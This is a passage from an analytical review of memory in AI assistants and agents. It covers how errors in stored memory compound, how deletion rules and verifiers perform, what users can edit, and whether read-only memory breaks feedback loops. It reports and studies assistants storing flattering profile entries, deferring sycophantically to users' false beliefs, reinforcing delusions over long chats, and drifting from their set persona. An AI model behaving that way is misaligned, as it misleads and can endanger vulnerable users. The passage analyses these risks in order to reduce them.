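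Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, in which the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembles the stored answer. They found the same pattern when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ran AgentDriver. Some of this similarity would exist without copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A comparison with error-free memory is more convincing. The researchers let AgentDriver look up the same cases, but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones from the dataset. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the stored paths had been causing some of its failures. When the agent stored everything or used the loose check, the gap between the two versions widened over time. With the strict check, the agent overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 tasks.

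The widening gap looks much like amplification, since the agent's new mistakes went back into memory. But the store began with correct paths and gradually filled with the agent's own, so the agent would have encountered its own errors increasingly often even if each error rarely produced another. Separating the two effects would require tracing each wrong path back to the case the agent had copied.

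### Deleting cases that led to failures

A case can pass the check and still turn out to be a bad example. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested a rule that deletes a case if the tasks that used it went badly on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k \le \beta$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has looked up the case, $u_k$ is the score of the $k$-th task that used it, and $\beta$ is a threshold. The rule applies only after about five uses, because an average over one or two tasks is weak evidence. The score came from the same loose or strict check that decided what to store.

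| Agent | Strict check, no deletion | Strict check, deletion | Loose check, no deletion | Loose check, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the score was reliable. With the loose score, it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's performance by more than seven points, because a judge that scores results wrongly also causes good cases to be deleted. A simpler rule, which deleted cases the agent rarely looked up, shrank the memory by at least 60 per cent and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. When the researchers combined both rules with the strict check, EHRAgent solved 42.9 per cent of its tasks with 248 stored cases, compared with 38.9 per cent with 1,012 cases when nothing was deleted. The section on read-only access compares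 automatic pruning with a design that keeps no lessons.

AgentDriver also beat its error-free version by a wider margin with deletion than without. The researchers conclude that cases that have proved helpful can be better examples than cases that are merely correct. Curating memories by their results therefore selects for usefulness rather than truth. Useful memories are mostly also accurate for a self-driving car, but this may not hold for a user profile.

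### What counts as a good result for a user profile

A profile has no equivalent of the correct path, and the easiest score to get is whether the user liked the reply. Suppose a profile contains two entries, "Tends to start projects before checking the costs" and "An unusually original thinker". The first leads the assistant to raise objections, and the user likes two of the five replies it influences. The second leads to praise, and the user likes four out of five. With a threshold of 0.5, the deletion rule would remove the useful warning and keep the compliment.

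The numbers are invented, but users' ratings may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o's training in April 2025. Conversation length would be no better as a score, since the chats that Moore and colleagues studied also went on longer after romantic messages.

Some entries about a person can be checked against outside evidence. A booking can confirm the date of a trip, and an allergy test can show whether the person is allergic to shellfish. A user who objects to a wrong answer also provides feedback, although silence doesn't mean that the answer was right. For an entry about someone's talent or character, an independent judge would have to assess the person's work, as in the experiment proposed in the section on user profiles, and few people would want this for every line of their profile.

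### Checking entries against the conversation

Software can at least compare a new entry with the conversation it came from. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 entries that models had written from long test conversations. Half came from Chen and colleagues' HaluMem test and half from the LoCoMo collection. Each entry cited the passages it relied on.

Liu and Zhao split each entry into its claims and the connections between them, and counted the entry as supported only if the conversation supported every part. Two copies of a language model judged each part, and a third settled disagreements. Humans who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of these labels.

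The cited passages alone did not support 42.5 per cent of the LoCoMo entries and 51 per cent of the HaluMem entries. Many of them were correct but badly referenced. When the judges also saw up to twelve passages from a keyword search of the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60 per cent of these entries. Between 17 and 21 per cent of all entries remained unsupported.

One of these entries said that Sharon Brown, an invented user, was actively building a sports academy with the support of people around her. She only hoped to found one, and their support was general rather than specific to the academy. In another case, the memory said that a man had already made body modifications to his car when he was still learning about them.

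### How many unsupported entries get through

Three open models then acted as verifiers, deciding which entries to admit to memory. Liu and Zhao used the 391 entries for which they had a clear verdict, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. The verifiers admitted between 59 and almost 90 per cent of the unsupported entries. The table converts the reported rates into counts. "Stopped" means unsupported entries that the verifier rejected, and "lost" means supported entries that it rejected.

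| Verifier | Cited passages only | More of the conversation | More of the conversation and a list of claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 12 stopped, 30 lost | 15 stopped, 31 lost | 18 stopped, 29 lost |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26 stopped, 51 lost | 18 stopped, 9 lost | 32 stopped, 19 lost |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 stopped, 17 lost | 8 stopped, 8 lost | 9 stopped, 8 lost |

In most of these combinations, the verifier rejected at least as many good entries as bad ones. Checking would reduce the share of stored entries that are unsupported from 20 per cent to between 13.5 and 19 per cent.

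Even such a small improvement could stop errors from growing. With the invented values from the section on formal models, a verifier that lets through 59 per cent of errors would lower the multiplier from 1.025 to 0.99, so errors would slowly die out. One that lets through 90 per cent would lower it only to 1.02, so errors would keep growing.

An error that the assistant has already repeated may be harder to stop. Once the assistant has written "because of your allergy", the raw log contains a sentence that seems to confirm the allergy. A verifier could avoid this problem by accepting only the user's own words as evidence about the user. Liu and Zhao took a related precaution in their audit by not counting earlier memory entries as independent evidence.

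### True details that hide a false connection

One character in the test conversations was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. Every detail in that record appears in the conversation, and the only error is that the four months referred to the piano.

Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of examples to find out why verifiers miss such errors. When the relevant facts were scattered over several passages, Qwen detected 9 per cent of the false entries if it judged each entry as a whole, and 11 per cent if it had a list of claims to check. The researchers then replaced the true but insufficient facts with irrelevant text of the same length. Qwen accepted at most 10 per cent of the false entries, compared with 65 to 88 per cent before. The true details had therefore misled Qwen, not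 the length of the text. Each detail made the entry look better confirmed, although none established the connection.

Requiring a single passage to prove a whole entry would reject valid entries, because about a fifth of the entries that their citations fully supported needed several passages together. Checking each claim separately can miss errors, because each claim can be true even when the connection between them is unsupported. In a further test with 512 entries, Qwen caught 61 per cent of the unsupported connections when it judged entries as a whole but only 17 per cent when it checked them claim by claim. Gemma's rate fell from 94 per cent to zero.

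Longer checklists can also make verifiers reject valid entries. The researchers kept the entries and evidence the same but asked the verifiers to confirm four more statements, all of them true. Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93 to 3 per cent and Llama's from 97 to 36 per cent, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### The cost of rejecting a valid memory

To compare the two kinds of mistake, Liu and Zhao gave the models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and then asked them questions. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to nearly 100. The increases are so large because the researchers chose questions that the models could answer only with the correct memory.

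The two failures are not equally bad, however. The models had first passed a test of admitting when a record was missing, so many of their failures without a memory were probably honest admissions. An assistant that has forgotten a food allergy can ask about it again if it knows to ask, but one that has stored the wrong allergy has no reason to. Still, a rejected entry can be one that would have prevented harm, such as a note that the user becomes manic when short of sleep.

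Later consolidation can still change an entry that has passed the check. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rewriting and counted changes to an event's stated time and to whether it was described as planned, uncertain or real.

| Model and type of change | When first written | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma, certainty | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen, timing | 7% | 91% |
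| Qwen, certainty | 12% | 93% |

The entries and settings also differed between rounds, so the researchers don't attribute the whole increase to rewriting. Still, the figures are a good reason to check every rewrite against the raw log. If software compares each version only with the one before, it may let "hopes to" become "plans to" and then "is going to", because each change is small.

### What users can see and change

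As of late 2026, the three large assistants let users correct at least part of their memory:

| Assistant | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, saved memories and, under some replies, a list of sources | Correct the summary, edit or delete saved memories, mark a source as irrelevant |
| Claude | All entries, arranged by topic | Edit or delete any topic, on the settings page or by asking in a chat |
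| Gemini | Saved facts and, for paying users in the United States, a summary | Edit or delete saved facts, correct the summary, delete past chats |

Claude's list is the easiest for users to check, because Anthropic states that it contains everything Claude remembers. ChatGPT's summary and list of sources can both be incomplete, so an error could affect an answer without appearing in either.

ChatGPT also offers a button labelled "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. To remove something completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any copies in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Entries derived from the error can still remain if the user overlooks them. If the mistake came up in a chat that is still open, the user has to correct it there too.

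### Whether users review their memory

Anthropic switches memory on by default for personal accounts, and Google did the same when it introduced learning from past chats. Many people may therefore have a stored memory they have never looked at. OpenAI's experience suggests that users did not keep their saved memories up to date. In a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, the company said its old saved memories often became stale and "relied on users to manually manage updates".

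*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law. Only 4 per cent of the entries followed an explicit request, such as a message with the word "remember" or "forget", and 25 of the participants had made at least one such request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.6 per cent of 7,051 updates.

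These studies show who starts a memory but not whether the user later checks it. A user who corrects entries every week on the settings page, without mentioning it in a chat, would look completely passive in both. Dash and colleagues also reconstructed the entries from conversation records, which would probably still show entries the user had since deleted.

Some users curate what their assistant remembers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user describes saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and complains that the new summary has disrupted it. The user found the automatic system less useful because it gave less control over the exact wording.

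People who edit an AI's memory of them may also have aims other than accuracy. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), some people who used chatbots for emotional support wanted to remove old conversations, while one wanted to keep everything. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tested memory controls with people who had already wanted an AI to forget something. That group suits a study of privacy, but a user who enjoys a flattering profile has no wish for the AI to forget it.

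### When the user shares the false belief

Suppose a man tells his assistant for weeks that he can predict earthquakes from share prices. The assistant's memory now reads, "Has developed a working method for predicting earthquakes." If he opens the settings page, he will approve the entry. He may also strengthen it and delete an entry saying he has hardly slept since March. His edits would preserve the error and remove a reason for caution.

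Checking the memory against the conversation doesn't help much, because the user did say that his method works. Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the entries in their study had a direct basis in what the user had said. This suggests that most entries weren't invented, but it doesn't show whether the users were right. Ratings also fail, because the user will probably like replies that take his method seriously.

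A stricter verifier could require the wording "Says he can predict earthquakes", which is true whether or not the method works. The memory would then not present the belief as a fact. But later rewriting may drop "says", and attribution doesn't prevent sycophancy even when it is kept. The memories in PersistBench included beliefs described as the user's own, and the models still deferred to those beliefs.

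Reviewing the memory himself could help the man once he begins to doubt the belief, as John Jacquez and Allan Brooks did after talking to a different model. He can then delete the old entries so that they don't revive the belief in the next chat. The controls are therefore more useful for preventing a relapse than for ending a delusion.

### Review by a relative, a clinician or the provider

Another person could recognise the error earlier. Jacquez's family had doubts about his cosmology while ChatGPT was encouraging him. A relative also knows things that aren't in the conversation logs, such as whether the user has stopped going to work. OpenAI already lets parents manage some memory settings on a teenager's linked account, although OpenAI describes control over the feature rather than access to the entries.

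Relatives can be wrong too, and some users confide in a chatbot because of a relative. The assistant's memory of Brian Del Rosario included his divorce, so a spouse with the right to review it could have learned about his plans or deleted his account of a quarrel.

A clinician is better trained to tell an unusual idea from a delusion and has a duty of confidentiality. But most users don't have a clinician who could read the assistant's memory, and one who sees a patient once a month may be too late for a crisis that develops within days. A patient who knows that the clinician will read the entries may also stop telling the assistant about missed medication.

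The provider already has the text and could check it automatically for signs of a crisis. OpenAI says it may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations even if the user has switched memory off. Reviewing every profile would go much further and produce many false alarms. If one user in 1,000 had a dangerous delusion in memory, and a check found 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, about 98 of every 100 alerts would be false. These rates are invented, but the problem arises with any rare condition. The provider also has a commercial interest in replies that users like.

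### The privacy objection

A memory can reveal more than the conversations behind it, because it collects the most personal points in one place. Dash and colleagues classified 52 per cent of the entries as psychological, including one about a fear of failure in major career decisions. They found health information in the memories of 35 per cent of participants, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store such details unless asked. The health figure is approximate, because GPT-4o sorted the entries into legal categories such as health, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

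Anthropic largely favours privacy in its products for organisations. An employer can switch Claude's memory off but can't view or edit an employee's entries in the settings, and Anthropic doesn't log the employee's own changes. But standard exports of conversation history include memory entries, so this privacy isn't complete.

One reply to the objection is that software could send the relative only an alert, such as "Please ask him how he is sleeping", without showing them the memory. This protects the user's secrets better, but the relative has to trust an automated judgement that may be wrong, and even the alert reveals that something in the memory prompted it.

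A reviewer could also suspend an entry instead of deleting it. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* suggested a setting that would block certain memories and let the user restore them later. If the reviewer was wrong about the earthquake method, the user would lose only a few weeks of personalised replies.

The most promising reply is consent in advance. A user who is well could name a trusted person and agree on what that person may see or suspend, much as some people with bipolar disorder write down how they want others to treat them during an episode. They would also have to agree on whether the user can cancel the arrangement at any time. A user with that right may cancel when the arrangement is most needed, but without it, a healthy person who merely changes their mind is stuck with a supervisor. Such an agreement also requires the user to expect a crisis, and Allan Brooks,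 who had no history of mental illness, would have had little reason to make one.

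## Whether read-only access breaks the loop

Curation works only if a person or a program recognises the error. Read-only access doesn't depend on that, because nothing from a session enters memory, whether it is true or false. An assistant could still read that its user is "an unusually original thinker", but its praise in today's chat could not become another entry. Errors already in memory can't produce new entries, but they remain there, and the user can still repeat the assistant's words in a later session.

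Read-only access can break the loop only if no other program later turns the session's text into a memory entry. ChatGPT's background process, for example, writes its summary from past chats, so it could record an error even if the chat itself could not edit memory.

### Four restricted designs

| Design | What a session reads | What the design cuts | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory | Text that a person wrote or the developer fixed in advance | Write-back | Errors in the text persist and affect replies |
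| Locked identity file | A fixed description of the assistant, plus other notes that keep changing | Write-back to the identity file | Write-back to the other notes |
| Raw logs with temporary summaries | Logs of past sessions, or a summary made from them for this session and then deleted | Storage of summaries | Write-back of new logs, which later summaries draw on |
| Memory switched off | Nothing from earlier sessions | Write-back and retrieval | Errors within the session and in whatever the user brings to it |

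The last row applies if the setting stops both writing and reading. If it stops only reading, old entries can return when the user turns memory back on.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes safeguards for memory that agents rewrite. It says that errors accumulate in such memory, while in systems that only look up fixed documents, an error affects a single lookup. The claim about accumulation is right, but a false statement in a fixed document can affect every lookup that finds it.

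### Keeping the logs and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of these designs, using an agent they built to keep its logs but store no lessons. For each new task, the agent can read up to five logs of similar tasks directly, or a model can turn such logs into a pattern to imitate, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses among these options by checking which worked on similar tasks before. The software deletes the model's guidance after the task.

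The researchers tested three open models on three sets of simulated tasks: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with its memory growing as it worked, and then attempted new tasks. The table shows average success over the nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent stores | Average success |
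|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Logs, which it reads directly | 53.5% |
| Logs, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |

Even agents with stored lessons did much better on average than agents with no memory. But agents that stored both lessons and logs did worse than agents that stored only logs. The version with temporary guidance did best in seven of the nine combinations. It also needed slightly fewer model calls per task than the other three kinds of memory, although writing the guidance takes an extra call.

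The 6.4-point lead over plain logs shows the benefit of temporary guidance and of choosing when to use it. It doesn't show the benefit of discarding lessons, because neither version stores any. In a more relevant comparison across four settings, agents wrote the same kind of guidance and either discarded it after the task or stored it for later tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Discarded | Stored | Gain from discarding |
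|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Discarding the stored guidance helped every time, but this doesn't show that the guidance was false. A model had written it for one task, so it may have been right for that task and misleading for others. It may also have taken up space in the agent's input that a useful log could have filled. With only three runs per setting, the size of each gain is uncertain, though the gains for Llama are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

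Automatic pruning generally did not improve results from stored lessons. Wang and colleagues adapted a system called AutoRefine, which deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its lessons after every second round but keeps those the agent has used fewer than three times. It did better than plain stored lessons in one of six settings, matched them in one and did worse in four.

The scoring rule may be partly to blame. It multiplies a lesson's success rate by the logarithm of one plus the number of times the agent has used it. A lesson that succeeded in 15 of 30 uses therefore scores about 1.7, while one that succeeded in all four of its uses scores about 1.6. AutoRefine also writes and retrieves lessons differently from the plain version, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents did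 better when a reliable score decided which past cases to delete.

### Why this design is not read-only

The agent's logs keep growing, and they record what it did while following its temporary guidance. Suppose the guidance wrongly includes a step to search the cupboards before using the microwave. The agent searches them and eventually heats the egg, so the software stores the log as a success. For the next task, a model may read this log and recommend searching the cupboards again, repeating the error even though the original guidance no longer exists.

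Wang and colleagues acknowledge this route. Their design guarantees only that no agent can reuse a stored lesson, because it stores none. They did not measure how often an error passes from one piece of temporary guidance to the next, since their audit of faulty lessons covers only stored ones. The researchers made memory read-only for the final tests and kept the test tasks out of it, but by then the agent had written logs of up to 500 training tasks.

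The success rates are also weak evidence about logs that contain many errors. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a raw log did better than any kind of lesson, but it held only correct solutions.

A chat assistant with temporary summaries would have the same weakness, because its log includes its own replies. Summarizing only the user's messages would block the most direct route for errors to re-enter, but it would lose useful context, such as the question the user answered with "yes". It also would not help if the user had started repeating the assistant's mistaken claim.

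### What a fixed text does to performance

Two smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to read-only memory. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of instructions for AppWorld's simulated apps, each pair giving a correct rule and a wrong rule for the same situation. The researchers froze the instructions, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each set. It completed 40 per cent of the tasks with the correct rules, 23 per cent with no instructions and 20 per cent with the wrong rules. The correct rules helped substantially, but the difference between wrong rules and no instructions was only about one task, so this test can't establish how much harm a fixed error does.

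In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 checked lessons about online shopping before an agent stored them. The check raised the success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for an agent that relied on stored lessons. When the researchers then added the approved lessons, frozen, to the agent with logs and temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Freezing a text therefore doesn't make it useful, even if a capable model has approved it. Wang and colleagues published no measure of uncertainty for either experiment.

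Who wrote a fixed text can make a large difference to how well an agent performs with it. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how well agents complete 87 tasks with prepared instructions, which developers call skills. Skills that people selected and edited raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points in three configurations. When one session wrote the skills and a fresh session used them, success fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the level without skills. The fresh session had the finished instructions but not the reasoning behind them, much as a chat assistant has a summary without the conversation.

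But a person need not write the text. *Skill∞* (2026) presents an automatic method for improving skills and reports these results on the same benchmark with the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Automatically improved | 60.7% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent itself | 42.9% |

The comparison comes from the method's own developers, and human-curated skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows suggests that how a text is prepared matters more than whether a model or a person prepares it.

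Text written by a person can also make no difference. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, such as style guides, in three Python projects. The files did not measurably improve code correctness, although the test could have missed a gain of up to about 10 to 15 points. This may be because instruction files often add little information. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that model-written files mostly repeated a project's existing documentation and became more useful when the researchers removed that documentation.

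All these texts explain how to do a task. None of the experiments tested a fixed user profile, which might stop new compliments from accumulating but would also preserve any it already contained.

### A locked identity file

A developer who worries mainly about persona drift could lock the text that describes the assistant and leave the rest of memory writable. SemaClaw, Zhu and colleagues' design for personal agents, does part of this. It keeps the agent's role, style and lasting constraints in SOUL.md, its accumulated knowledge in MEMORY.md and the instructions for the current project in a third place. The software gives the model all three under separate headings. When the user switches projects, only the project instructions change. After compacting a long conversation, the software supplies the identity text again, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the summary's version of it.

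SemaClaw separates the agent's identity from other memory but does not lock it. The software writes SOUL.md only once, when it registers the agent, but both the user and the agent may edit the file afterwards. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe this identity as "fixed for the lifetime of an agent instance".

Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent registered as a code reviewer might, after many edits, describe itself as a general assistant. Other agents would still send it code to review, because they find it by its registered name. SemaClaw has no mechanism for detecting such drift, and when Zhu and colleagues describe the identity layer, they don't report measuring its effect on drift. They suggest that an agent could propose changes to its SOUL.md and a person could approve them. That would slow the loop, but a user who likes the new character may approve every change.

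*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) instead splits the agent's identity into a fixed core and a surface persona that may change. Because the core is fixed, an auditor can always tell from the records which agent acted, but the design deliberately allows the agent's manner to drift.

Experiments suggest that a fixed text can keep a persona stable if the model keeps receiving it. Fraile Navarro never saw the agent Paul lose its persona when the description was present on every turn. Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder restored the usual assistant tone after long coding sessions. But neither experiment combined the fixed text with months of notes written in a different character.

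An experiment by Alisch and colleagues gives the best reason to doubt that locking the identity file is enough. An authoritarian agent's memory changed the behaviour of ordinary agents that had kept their own persona text. A developer who wants a stable character would therefore also have to restrict what the writable notes can contain about the assistant and its behaviour.

### Loops that survive read-only access

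An error already in a read-only memory stays there until somebody edits the text. In the illustrative multiplier, this is the case where errors neither spread nor die out. The user also loses the correction that rewriting sometimes provides. The errors that Xiao and colleagues planted, for example, became rarer as the model rewrote its summary.

For a single error, freezing the memory can therefore do more harm than leaving it writable. With the invented rates from the section on formal models and a multiplier of 0.98, one error in a writable memory would cause an average of 7.5 wrong replies before it and all its copies were gone. In a read-only memory, the same error would cause that many after 50 sessions and then keep causing more. This comparison leaves out the new errors that the writable memory would also collect.

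A correct entry can also become wrong when a user changes jobs, recovers from an illness or cancels a trip, and in a read-only memory it will stay wrong until someone updates it.

The user can also carry the assistant's words from one chat to the next. A man who believes he can predict earthquakes may open a new chat with "Last week you confirmed that my method works", or paste in the old reply. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users spiralled without any stored memory, and people who paste spiral personas into new chats don't depend on it either.

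The person who writes the read-only text may also rely on the assistant. A user may ask the assistant to draft a profile and paste it into the settings. A developer may have a model draft the identity file from transcripts of earlier sessions. In both cases, the session cannot write to memory, but a person puts its output there. If that person checks every line, the protection comes from curation and has the same limits as other curation.

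Finally, a single session can be long enough for a delusion to develop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the chat logs of 19 users to estimate how long the influence of one delusional message lasts. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in less than one chatbot message, while the influence of the chatbot's own messages on its later ones took about 2.5 messages to halve. If the chatbot sends another delusional message before the effect of the last one has faded, the effects add up. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the estimated odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional.

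These are statistical associations, so something else in the conversation may have affected both the earlier and the later messages. If the estimates are roughly right, however, restricting memory would not weaken this influence, because the earlier messages would still be in the model's input. The user would have to start a new chat to remove them.

### No direct trial with chat users

A limited search of research preprints found no trial that compared ordinary memory with read-only memory or no memory among people who use chat assistants, including vulnerable users, though one may exist. The evidence for restricting write access therefore comes from agents that carry out tasks whose results software can check.

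*The Dynamics of Delusion* describes manipulating a chatbot's behaviour to find out whether it makes people delusional as unethical. This objection is strong against a trial that would make a chatbot more flattering, but weaker against one that switches memory off for some volunteers, since users can already do this themselves. Even then, a participant might lose a stored note that would have made the assistant more careful.

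Testing with simulated users avoids the risk to people. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on chat histories donated by 22 people. They varied the users' tone and knowledge of health to create 1,584 personas, each of which talked to an assistant with memory over 60 sessions. In two versions of the simulation, the persona described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. It later returned to the crisis in one version and never mentioned it again in the other. A control version had no crisis.

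After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in comparable parts of the control conversations, mainly because it recommended steps too early. It also often left out support that clinicians would expect, such as following up on the crisis and planning what to do next. But the assistant had memory in every version, so these results don't show whether memory helped or harmed.

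The researchers could answer that question by running the same simulation with writable memory, with read-only memory and with no memory. They would also have to measure the drawbacks of read-only access. An assistant that cannot record a user's crisis cannot ask about it in the next session unless the user brings it up or somebody else adds it to the memory.
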